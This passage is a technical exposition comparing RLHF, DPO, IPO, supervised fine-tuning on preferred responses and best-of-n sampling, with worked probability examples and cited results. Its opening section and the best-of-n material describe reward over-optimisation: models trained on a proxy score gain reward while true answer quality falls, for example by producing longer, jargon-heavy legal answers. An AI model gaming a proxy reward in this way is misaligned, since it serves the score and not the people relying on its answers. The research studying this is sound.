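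*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with rubrics, written criteria against which a grader scores each answer. In an ordinary run on medical questions, scores on the training rubric and on a separate benchmark rose together at first. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

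The decline can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Such a small test could exaggerate the change, but a comparison on 320 questions after the full run leaves little doubt about the direction. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and answered correctly only 4 that the original had got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

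These experiments used rubric scores and a proxy for legal reasoning, so they can't establish how soon a reward model fitted to preference pairs will fail. True reward also doesn't have to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among sampled responses, in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how errors in the proxy reward relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

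Developers can collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Labellers can then reject responses like D once they become common. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

However, a better reward model may not be enough. Zhang and Ranganath replaced the learned rewards with the judge's preference probabilities, which they also used to measure success, and RLHF's results did not improve.

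## Training with DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by working backwards from RLHF's solution. Under the right conditions, the two methods share an ideal model but train toward it with different losses. The DPO loss is not an h-win rate, so a model's loss can improve while its win rate gets worse.

### Deriving the loss from RLHF's target

For one prompt, RLHF's target distribution is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The derivation of DPO turns this formula around:

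1. Take logs and solve for the score: r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.
2. Put the scores of two responses into the Bradley–Terry model. The term β · log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. The result is P(y beats y') = σ(β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] − β · log[π*(y') / π_ref(y')]).
3. Replace π* with π_θ, the model in training. The right-hand side is now the model's implied preference probability.
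4. Choose θ to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(β · log[π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]).

The cancellation in step 2 makes the method practical, because Z is a sum over every possible response.

In the three-response example, the reference model has an implied probability of 0.5 for every pair and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. RLHF's target at β = 1 assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which are 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4 times the reference probabilities. Dividing 5.4 by 0.6 gives 9, the true odds of A over B, and dividing 0.6 by 0.4 gives 1.5, the true odds of B over C. The implied probabilities are therefore all correct. The loss on records that compare different responses is 0.555, the lowest possible value, which is above zero because labellers disagree.

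DPO's optimum is the RLHF target if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, data are unlimited, the network can represent the target, and a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. That optimum then has the highest logit-win rate of any model whose KL divergence from the reference model is no greater. DPO therefore keeps regularised win rate-consistency, with the logit as h.

### How the updates compare with win rate optimisation

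Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. The update scales both changes by β times the model's implied probability that the losing response is preferred. This factor is β/2 at the start of training and falls to 0.1β once the model's implied probability for the recorded winner reaches 0.9.

Every record therefore has the same weight at the start of training, and the average push on a response depends only on how much more often it wins than loses. If the reference model independently wrote both responses in every pair, the average first step is exactly 2β times the gradient of plain win rate against the reference model. With one adjustable number per response and β = 1, the pushes on A, B and C are +0.074, 0 and −0.074, which are twice the gradients calculated earlier for optimising win rate directly.

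The two methods diverge as training changes the model. Win rate optimisation keeps drawing responses from the current model and weighting them by their average preference, while DPO reuses the same pairs, with weights that depend on the model's implied probabilities. This helps explain why a short DPO run can reliably raise the win rate while a longer run on the same loss does not.

### Bad responses that are missing from the data

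According to Zhang and Ranganath, DPO lacks win rate-correspondence partly because it trains on stored pairs of responses that do not change when the model does. The loss can therefore leave out responses that the model has begun to produce.

Suppose again that the reference model gives a fourth response, D, once in a thousand times, and that labellers always reject it. A dataset of 300 pairs has a 55% chance of not containing D. A model trained on such a dataset could give A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.054, 0.030, 0.016 and 0.900. The first three are in the same proportions as in RLHF's target, and without D in the data, the DPO loss depends only on those proportions. The model therefore has the lowest possible loss, 0.555, with a win rate of 0.07 and a KL divergence of 5.95. The reference model has a higher loss, but a win rate of 0.5 and a divergence of zero.

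If the model stored a separate number for each response, training would barely change D's probability, because D isn't in any of the stored pairs. In a real network, the responses share parameters, so updates on A, B and C can raise or lower D's probability. The DPO loss doesn't measure this change, because it compares the model with the reference model only on the stored pairs. RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the model's own responses, so the penalty rises as D becomes more common.

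### A counterexample with online sampling

Online DPO draws new pairs of responses during training and gets a verdict on each pair. If one response comes from the current model and the other from the anchor, the pairs match those in the definition of win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show that correspondence fails even then, because the loss also depends on the implied probability, which changes with the model and is correct for every pair only when the model reaches the target.

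The counterexample uses the three-response example with β = 1 and the reference model as the anchor. It compares a "C-heavy" model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, with a "B-heavy" model, which gives them probabilities of 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The last column of the table shows RLHF's objective, the average reward minus the KL divergence.

| Model | Online DPO loss (lower is better) | Win rate | KL divergence | RLHF objective |
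|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.463 |
| C-heavy | 0.588 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.716 |
| B-heavy | 0.638 | 0.708 | 0.863 | 0.769 |
| RLHF target | 0.476 | 0.686 | 0.611 | 0.916 |

The C-heavy model has the lower loss, but it has a lower win rate and is further from the reference model. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee a higher win rate or a smaller distance from the reference model, so DPO lacks regularised win rate-correspondence as well. The choice of h does not explain this result, because the B-heavy model also has the higher logit-win rate, 1.17 against 1.13.

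The implied probabilities explain the reversal.

| Comparison | True probability | Implied, C-heavy | Implied, B-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.867 |
| A beats C | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.996 |
| B beats C | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.972 |

Both models are badly wrong about B and C. The C-heavy model loses win rate because it often gives C where B would have done better, but the B-heavy model's overconfidence in B does not lower its win rate. The DPO loss depends on the distance between the implied and true probabilities, in either direction. On comparisons of B with C, it is 1.22 for the C-heavy model and 1.44 for the B-heavy one. The C-heavy model still has the lower overall loss if comparisons of a response with itself are left out, at 0.557 against 0.617.

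A model can have a lower online loss than the target. For example, a model with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 has a loss of 0.459, compared with 0.476 for the target. Its loss is lower because it produces A more often, and comparisons that involve A have more predictable outcomes. Online methods avoid training towards such a model by treating the sampling probabilities as fixed when they calculate each gradient. The gradient is then zero at the target, but the loss is still a poor way to compare models.

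### IPO and other direct losses

Zhang and Ranganath extend both objections to direct alignment algorithms in general, the family of methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lists eleven such losses. Most are functions of the gap

Δ = log[π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

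or of something close to it. DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ). A variant called cDPO assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and mixes in the loss for the opposite verdict. SimPO drops the reference model, adjusts the log-probabilities for length and requires the winner to lead by a margin.

IPO, the method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built on plain win rate, minimises (Δ − 1/(2β))², where Δ is the gap. If y beats y' with probability P, the best gap for that pair alone is (2P − 1)/(2β). For a unanimous preference (P = 1) and β = 0.1, the best gap is 5, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

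If the same generator independently wrote both responses in every pair, IPO's least-squares solution sets each response's log-ratio to its average preference divided by β, plus a constant. Plain win rate optimisation against that generator has the same target, so IPO keeps regularised win rate-consistency for plain win rate. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, IPO's ideal solution assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.863, 0.104 and 0.033.

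IPO fails correspondence for the same reasons as DPO. Any loss that depends only on Δ has the problem shown by the model that gives D 90% of the time, because a common factor in the probabilities of A, B and C cancels. Online sampling doesn't remove the other fault either. At β = 1, the online IPO loss is 4.95 for the C-heavy model and 8.53 for the B-heavy model, so IPO also favours the C-heavy model, which has the lower win rate and the greater divergence.

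### Early evidence of the mismatch

Researchers noticed these problems in trained models before Zhang and Ranganath gave their explanation. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported the low ranking accuracies described earlier and found that DPO has limited ability to reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair. The same year, Razin and colleagues analysed how DPO can lower the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response.

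Even perfect training can leave a pair ranked wrongly. At β = 2, RLHF's target in the three-response example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.266, 0.444 and 0.290. Labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, but the reference model produces B five times as often as A, and the penalty is strong enough to keep B more likely. DPO has the same target, so low ranking accuracy alone doesn't show that its training has failed.

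The probabilities of both the winner and the loser can fall because the DPO loss depends on the gap between them. If the winner's probability halves and the loser's falls to a tenth of its value, the loss decreases. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either. In the example with D, the probability of A, the best response, fell from 0.1 to 0.054 while the loss reached its minimum.

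Having only one label per pair of responses adds to the problem, because a network flexible enough to fit every label can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implied scores tend towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with a probability near zero.

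Lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this explains why developers have found it useful to stop DPO after one pass through the data, well before any sign of overfitting, or to choose checkpoints by win rate.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's target gives the preferred response in every stored pair a higher probability than the rejected one. In symbols, the condition is

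log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)] / β > 0.

For A and B in the example, the first term is −1.61 and the difference in scores is 2.20, so the condition holds only if β is below about 1.37, and the target at β = 2 does not meet it.

They argue that DPO's loss on a pair always falls as the winner's lead grows, so DPO pushes the lead towards infinity, while RLHF stops at a finite value that may leave the loser ahead. This is true if A wins every stored comparison with B. But under Bradley–Terry, B wins 10% of them, and the loss on those comparisons falls as A's lead shrinks. Raising the implied probability of A over B from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the average loss across all the comparisons from 0.325 to 0.346. At β = 2, DPO's minimum is therefore still RLHF's target, even though the condition fails.

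Conversely, if the data contain no wins for B, DPO's ideal gap is infinite at every β, including values that satisfy the condition. One-sided labels therefore break the equivalence however the reference model ranks A and B. Yang and colleagues' proof omits the reversed labels, so it does not refute the claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum with unlimited data.

Their practical warning still holds despite this objection. A model can have a lower DPO loss than the reference model and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. The updates also shrink as the loss falls, so training may stall before the order of the two responses changes. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's target, the optimal compromise between reward and penalty, can also have the wrong order.

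They estimated that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20. Much of the spread probably comes from length, since longer responses have lower probabilities. The small correction is also suspicious, because at β = 0.1 it implies an average score difference of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, labellers would then prefer the winner only 50.5% of the time. If the reward model's scores were not on the log-odds scale, the true violation rate could be lower.

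Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The violation rate rose to 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%. They then trained these models with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires the preferred response to lead by an extra margin. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares models' answers with a fixed opponent's, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the starting model is poor. The experiment does not test the claim about equivalence, because they did not train an RLHF model from the same starting points.

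### When a network is too small

Shi and colleagues include DPO in their study of network size, which assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and true Bradley–Terry preferences. The table compares RLHF and DPO on RLHF's objective, calculated with the true scores.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the target | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
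| Language model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO does better in the top right because it has no separate reward model that could introduce error. In the bottom left, DPO can do worse because it finds the model that best fits the recorded comparisons, which may not be the best model the network can represent.

For example, suppose the network must always give C four times as often as A, as the reference model does. Records of B against C outnumber those of A against B by four to one. B wins exactly half of all these records, so DPO leaves the model at the reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, RLHF changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.152, 0.240 and 0.608, which raises its objective from 0.463 to 0.479. But every model of this restricted form has a plain win rate of 0.5, so RLHF does better than DPO here only on its own objective, which corresponds to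 logit-win rate.

When the reward model and the language model are both inadequate but have the same limitations, RLHF and ordinary DPO produce equally good models. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can sometimes beat both, because its samples reflect the current language model, while RLHF's reward model learns from a fixed dataset.

They also argue that a language model needs more capacity than a reward model for the same task. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model has to assign probabilities to the first word before the rest exists. The ideal probability for each word depends on how good the continuations are likely to be under the reference model, so a simple rule for scoring responses can require complicated word probabilities.

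Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was perfect and half of the language model's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the whole language model was trainable but only the last layers of the reward model were. The networks were small and the experimenters imposed the limitations, so the results support the direction of each effect but don't show which case is typical of large models.

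### How much data each method needs

The same difference in difficulty could mean that DPO needs more comparisons. Shi and colleagues study two-word responses described by d features, of which only k affect the reward directly. With n comparisons, a reward model's average squared error in score differences can shrink in proportion to k · log(d)/n. DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n, because its ideal word probabilities combine the reward with the reference model's behaviour, so they can depend on all d features.

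The faster rate requires searching over possible sets of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of √(k · log(d)/n). Their lower limit for DPO applies once n is at least of order d², and in that range the practical estimator's bound is larger than d/n. A reward model can therefore need less data in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish this advantage for the practical estimator.

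Their experiment gives more direct support. They trained reward models and DPO models from the same starting network on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, for two kinds of preference. As the data became scarcer, the reward models outperformed the implied scores of the DPO models. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods need the same amount of data in a simpler setting, where the score is a weighted sum of features of the whole response and the language model has the matching form.

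### Why β does not control the distance reliably

A smaller β puts RLHF's target further from the reference model. Kruzhilov shows that a model trained with DPO may not move further away, because β also multiplies the gradient. At a fixed learning rate, a very small β makes the updates too weak to move the model.

Kruzhilov trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct using plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence was 0.54 per token (a word or word fragment) at β = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the usual theory predicts. But at the smallest values of β, the model stayed close to its starting point. Gradients measured at the first step were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

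This pattern fits a simple model in which updates become negligible once the gradient with respect to Δ falls below a tolerance τ. Training then ends at Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1). The gap is zero when β is 2τ or less, peaks near β = 4.6τ and then declines. Adaptive optimisers, which are standard for language models, partly mask the effect because they rescale each update. Kruzhilov still observed it with one of them at very small β.

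The same dependence means that losses at different values of β can't be compared. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a gap of 10 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 100 at β = 0.01 both give 0.313. Kruzhilov found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. A developer who chooses β by the lowest validation loss is therefore comparing numbers on different scales, and the problems with correspondence also apply.

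### What online sampling repairs

Online sampling largely solves the problem of missing responses. If the model starts giving D 90% of the time, about 90% of the new pairs contain D, and labellers reject it in nearly all of them. The online loss for that model is about 8.6, compared with 0.693 for the reference model, and the updates quickly lower D's probability.

A suitable choice of pairs can also bring the updates closer to RLHF's. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler called PILAF that picks at random between two procedures. The first draws both responses from the current model. The second draws one response from a distribution further from the reference model than the current model is, and one from a distribution closer to the reference model. The gradient of the online DPO loss is then proportional to the gradient of RLHF's objective, plus an error. The error is small when the implied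 score differences are nearly right, but the bound on it grows roughly exponentially with the range of the rewards. In the GPT-2 experiments, increasing the scale of the rewards widened RLHF's lead over online DPO.

Online sampling cannot make up for a language model that is too limited to represent the target. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can still be strictly better than DPO in that case, even when DPO uses PILAF. Online sampling also takes time to generate responses and requires new verdicts throughout training, from people or a judge model. Much of DPO's original appeal was that it needed no new responses or verdicts.

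DPO has considerable appeal when the stored pairs resemble what the model will generate. The developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then needs only the model being trained in memory. Shi and colleagues describe DPO's training as more stable than RLHF's because it is supervised learning on fixed data. DPO is also the better choice when the available reward model would be poor. RLHF and DPO share an ideal solution, but that doesn't help RLHF much if its optimiser can't get near it.

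## Fine-tuning on preferred responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the winning responses does not achieve the highest attainable win rate, even with perfect training on unlimited data. Zhang and Ranganath derive the exact size of the gap.

### The target distribution

SFT on preferred responses keeps the winner of each pair, then fits the model to the winners by maximum likelihood. Suppose both responses to a prompt are sampled independently from the initial model π₀, and let g(y) be the average preference for y over responses from π₀.

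1. The first response is y and wins with probability π₀(y) · g(y).
2. The second response is y and wins with the same probability, so y makes up a share 2 · π₀(y) · g(y) of the winners.
3. These shares sum to 1, because the average of g is the model's win rate against itself, 0.5.
4. The average SFT loss is a constant plus the KL divergence of the model from the distribution of winners. It is lowest when the model reproduces that distribution.

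The target is therefore π_SFT(y) = 2 · π₀(y) · g(y). In the three-response example, if a pair of identical responses counts as one win for that response, a thousand records contain on average 174 wins for A, 500 for B and 326 for C, so their target probabilities are 0.174, 0.500 and 0.326.

The factor 2g(y) lies between 0 and 2, so SFT can at most double the probability of a response. SFT multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1.74, 1 and 0.81, while RLHF at β = 1 multiplies them by 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4. RLHF's factor is exponential in the score, and a developer can make it as large as they like by lowering β, a setting that SFT doesn't have.

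The bound also limits the damage from errors. If the labels always wrongly favour D, the rare bad response from the earlier examples, SFT raises its probability from 0.1% to at most 0.2%, whereas RLHF with a faulty reward produced D about 90% of the time. SFT has no such limit on reducing probabilities, so a response that nearly always loses almost disappears.

The initial model appears in the formula only as the source of the data. If a weaker model generated the pairs, SFT moves the trained model towards the weaker model's better responses, which may be worse than those the trained model produced before SFT.

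### How much the win rate can rise

Theorem 5.1 gives the win rate of the SFT target against the initial model:

win rate = 0.5 + 2 · (variance of g under π₀, averaged over prompts).

The proof takes three steps for a single prompt:

1. The win rate is the sum of π_SFT(y) · g(y), which equals the sum of 2 · π₀(y) · g(y)², or twice the average of g² under π₀.
2. The average of g² is the variance of g plus the square of its mean, and the mean is 0.5.
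3. Twice the variance plus 2 × 0.25 gives the formula.

If labellers like all of a model's responses equally, the variance is zero and SFT gains nothing. In the example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.372² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.093² = 0.0173, so the win rate is 0.535. The maximum is 0.872, which means SFT achieves about 9% of the possible gain.

SFT therefore lacks win rate-consistency, and the earlier comparison of validation losses showed that it also lacks win rate-correspondence. Its target stays close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.030, but the target's win rate is only 0.0002 below the best possible at that divergence.

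Zhang and Ranganath prove that the SFT win rate is below 1 whenever the initial model can give three or more responses. A short argument shows that it is at most 2/3, whatever the preferences. If we draw three responses from the initial model and compare each pair once, at most one of them can win both its comparisons, so the chance that the first does so is at most 1/3. That chance equals the average of g², where g is the chance that a response beats another drawn from the initial model. The win rate is twice this average, so it is at most 2/3.

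SFT reaches a win rate of 2/3 when labellers always agree on a strict ranking and the responses are varied enough that ties are very rare. One of any three sampled responses then always beats the other two, and average preference is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Best-of-two sampling also has a win rate of 2/3, because the winner of a pair is the better of two draws.

Disagreement among labellers lowers the maximum win rate that SFT can reach. If labellers picked the higher-ranked response 84% of the time, the rate inferred earlier from agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, the SFT win rate would be 0.577.

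### Stricter filters and more varied samples

Theorem 5.2 extends the result to any filter that decides whether to keep a response by looking at the prompt, the pair and the verdict. Let F(y) be the probability that the filter keeps y, averaged over opponents and verdicts. Then

win rate = 0.5 + average over prompts of Cov(F, g) / E(F),

where Cov is the covariance and E the mean, both under the initial model. The covariance is large when the filter tends to keep the responses that labellers like. E(F) is the selection rate, the share of sampled responses that survive. Keeping every winner means F = g, which turns the covariance into the variance and the selection rate into 0.5, and so gives back Theorem 5.1.

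The table applies four filters to the three-response example.

| Responses kept | Selection rate | Covariance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winners | 0.50 | 0.0173 | 0.535 |
| A random half of the winners | 0.25 | 0.0087 | 0.535 |
| Winners of pairs whose responses differ | 0.29 | 0.0229 | 0.579 |
| Only A | 0.10 | 0.0372 | 0.872 |

Discarding half the data at random halves both terms and leaves the result unchanged, so a low selection rate helps only if the filter removes the right responses. Dropping identical pairs helps here because B and C are often paired with themselves and counted as preferred, while A seldom is. The last filter reaches the maximum, but it requires the developer to know which response is best and discards nine-tenths of the samples.

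More varied samples can also raise the highest win rate that SFT can reach. If a sampler produced A, B and C equally often, SFT on the winners would have a win rate of 0.673 against the original reference model. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend showing labellers responses that vary more in quality.

However, the theorem describes improvement over whichever model produced the samples, so more varied samples do not always produce a better model. Suppose half the samples come from the reference model and half are a useless response that always loses to the others. The variance rises, and the trained model beats this sampler 62.9% of the time. But a quarter of the pairs contain the useless response twice, so the trained model still gives it 25% of the time and beats the reference model in only 38.4% of comparisons.

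### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, can supply training data as well as answers for users. With a strict ranking and negligible ties, its win rate against the original model is n/(n + 1). The opponent's response is one more draw from the same model, so each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n loses only when the opponent's draw is the best.

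This result follows from the reasoning in Theorem 5.2, although the theorem's filter takes only two responses at a time. Here a response survives if it beats the n − 1 others, so F = g^(n−1) and the selection rate is 1/n. The covariance is (n − 1)/(2n(n + 1)), and dividing it by the selection rate gives (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), which equals n/(n + 1) − 0.5. Going from n = 2 to n = 8 lowers the covariance from 0.083 to 0.049, but the selection rate falls faster, from 1/2 to 1/8, so the ratio rises.

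In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compare best-of-n with the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They assume that the scorer is always right and that the scores vary continuously. A response's average preference, g, is then its percentile among the original model's responses. Best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by n · g^(n−1), while the optimal policy multiplies it by a constant times e^(cg), where c sets the KL divergence from the original model. This optimal policy is the target of plain win rate optimisation, with c = 1/β.

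| n | Win rate | KL divergence | Highest win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.804 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 0.890 |

The divergences come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that earlier work treated the formula as exact when it is only an upper bound. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the difference is tiny when a model has a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability.

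Best-of-n is further from optimal when there are few distinct responses and labellers disagree. In the three-response example, with a scorer that ranks A above B above C, best-of-eight gives them probabilities of 0.570, 0.430 and 0.001. Its win rate is 0.712 at a divergence of 0.92, while plain win rate optimisation reaches 0.735 at the same divergence. Because best-of-n depends only on the order of the responses, much of its divergence comes from eliminating C, even though replacing C with B raises the win rate far less than replacing B with A. The claim that best-of-n is "essentially optimal" holds for a fine-grained, strict ranking, but not for preferences in general.

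### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n requires generating n responses to every prompt. With distillation, the developer generates the best-of-n responses in advance and trains a model to produce similar ones in a single draw. SFT on these responses trains the model toward the best-of-n distribution, but Gui and colleagues observed only marginal improvement over the starting model. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since SFT doesn't use the rejected responses.

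Their alternative, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n responses. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-ratio between the best and worst responses exceeds the original model's by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

This gap equals 1 for n = 2 and 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards it with IPO's squared loss and adds an SFT loss on the best responses. With the squared loss alone, the probabilities of both responses can fall, as they can with DPO, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. The SFT loss counteracts this. The developer doesn't have to search for a β, because n determines the gap.

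Gui and colleagues tested the methods on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8b, an open model. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and unwanted changes than SFT, DPO or IPO. DPO and IPO could match its win rate only with large side effects, such as nearly doubling average response length. Estimated KL divergence did not capture these length changes well, which is a reason to be cautious about using it as the only measure of distance.

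The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training samples and scored the results, so the experiment shows how well each method imitates selection by a perfect scorer. It does not test what happens when the scorer is wrong. The weak SFT result may also be specific to this setup, since Zhang and Ranganath found that SFT on preferred responses performed about as well as their theorem predicts.

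### When the scorer is wrong

With a larger n, best-of-n is more likely to return a response that the scorer overrates. Suppose the scorer ranks A, B and C correctly but puts D, the rare bad response, above all of them. Best-of-n then returns D whenever it appears among the draws, which happens 0.8% of the time with eight draws, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The true win rate rises to 0.83 at about 36 draws, then falls to 0.32 at 1,000.

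Huang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that best-of-n is statistically suboptimal in general because of such over-optimisation. They measured success by expected true reward and assumed that the learned reward had a small squared error on the original model's responses. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure success by win rate and replace squared error with ε, the average rate at which the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two responses from the original model is better. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not ε or the response best-of-n chooses.

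They compare best-of-n with any other policy a developer might hope to match. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = n / log(1/ε).

The first term reflects errors in the scorer. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, so it can amplify a mistake by at most a factor of n. The second term measures how much of the other policy best-of-n cannot reproduce. E_M is the sum, over all responses, of the amount by which the other policy's probability exceeds M times the original model's. If the other policy is "always A" in the example, E_M is 0.2 at M = 8 and zero when M is 10 or more.

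Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method limited to sampling from the original model and reading the learned scores can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore nearly optimal for win rate when n is chosen well.

The conclusion changes because win rate counts each lost comparison as one loss, however large the difference in reward. The earlier proof used rare responses whose true reward was very high. Missing these responses can greatly reduce expected reward, but it hardly affects the win rate. The two results are compatible, and which one a developer should rely on depends on whether the size of a success or failure matters.

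The developer still has to choose n well, which is hard without a reliable measure of true win rate. To make large n safe, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many responses and choosing one at random from the top 1/M by score. This multiplies D's probability by at most about M, however many responses the developer draws. With M = 8 and many draws, the example's true win rate settles at about 0.79 instead of collapsing.

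When the scorer is right, choosing at random from the top responses gives a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence than best-of-n. With a strict ranking, a random choice from the top quarter has a win rate of 0.875 and a KL divergence of 1.39, while best-of-eight has a higher win rate, 0.889, and a lower divergence, 1.20. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant choice when developers don't need protection against a large n.

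Both guarantees extend to other opponents, but the error term grows with L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability to the original model's probability for any response. A much stronger opponent may often give answers that the original model almost never produces, which would make L so large that the guarantees are useless.

### Repeated rounds of filtering and training

A developer can sample from the newly trained model, filter the responses and train again. Zhang and Ranganath list two such methods, RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning) and ReST (reinforced self-training), as generalisations of SFT on preferred responses. Gui and colleagues mention that Meta also used best-of-n samples in iterative fine-tuning of its Llama 2 language models.

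If the ranking is strict and training is perfect, t rounds of training on the better of two responses produce the best-of-2^t distribution, because the better of two best-of-two responses is the best of four. Five rounds match best-of-32, with a win rate of 0.970 against the original model, but each round needs only two samples per training example.

In the three-response example, with fresh labels for each round, the win rate against the reference model rises from 0.535 after one round to 0.586, 0.658, 0.741, 0.813 and 0.854 after six. The gains grow at first because A becomes more common, which increases the variance of average preference. They shrink once most responses are A and little variety is left to select from. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited rounds lead to "always A", so repetition removes the limit that a single round imposes.

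Repetition also removes the ceiling's protection, because only the developer's decision to stop keeps the model near its starting point. If a fixed, faulty scorer favours D, ten rounds have the same effect as best-of-1,024, and the model gives D about 64% of the time. Collecting fresh human verdicts in each round would prevent this.

When preferences form a cycle, repeated training on winners doesn't converge, whereas Nash-MD does. In the cycle where each preference has a probability of 0.9, each round of training on winners lowers the product of the model's probabilities for the three responses, unless they are already equal. The model therefore moves away from the equal mixture, which no opponent can beat.

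### Filtering as reinforcement learning

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof, based on work by Qin and Springenberg, that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. The proof assumes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A win over the anchor can play the same role. When π₀ wrote both responses, the argument runs as follows:

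1. Rewrite the trained model's win rate as an average over the stored samples, weighting each win by u = π_θ(y)/π₀(y). The weight corrects for the samples having come from the initial model.
2. Replace u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u.
3. The result is win rate ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · (average of log u over the winners).

Only the last average changes during training, and maximising it is the same as SFT on the winners. At the start, when u = 1 for every response, the two sides are equal and have the same gradient. The first SFT step is therefore in the same direction as a step of direct win rate optimisation. If the model has one adjustable number per response, the first SFT step is identical to DPO's average first step at β = 1.

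The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from its starting point. In the three-response example, the bound is highest at the SFT target, where it guarantees a win rate of at least 0.515 and the true win rate is 0.535. For a model that always answers A, the bound is minus infinity, although the true win rate is 0.872. SFT stops short of that win rate because it maximises the bound, which heavily penalises the model for dropping any response that sometimes wins.

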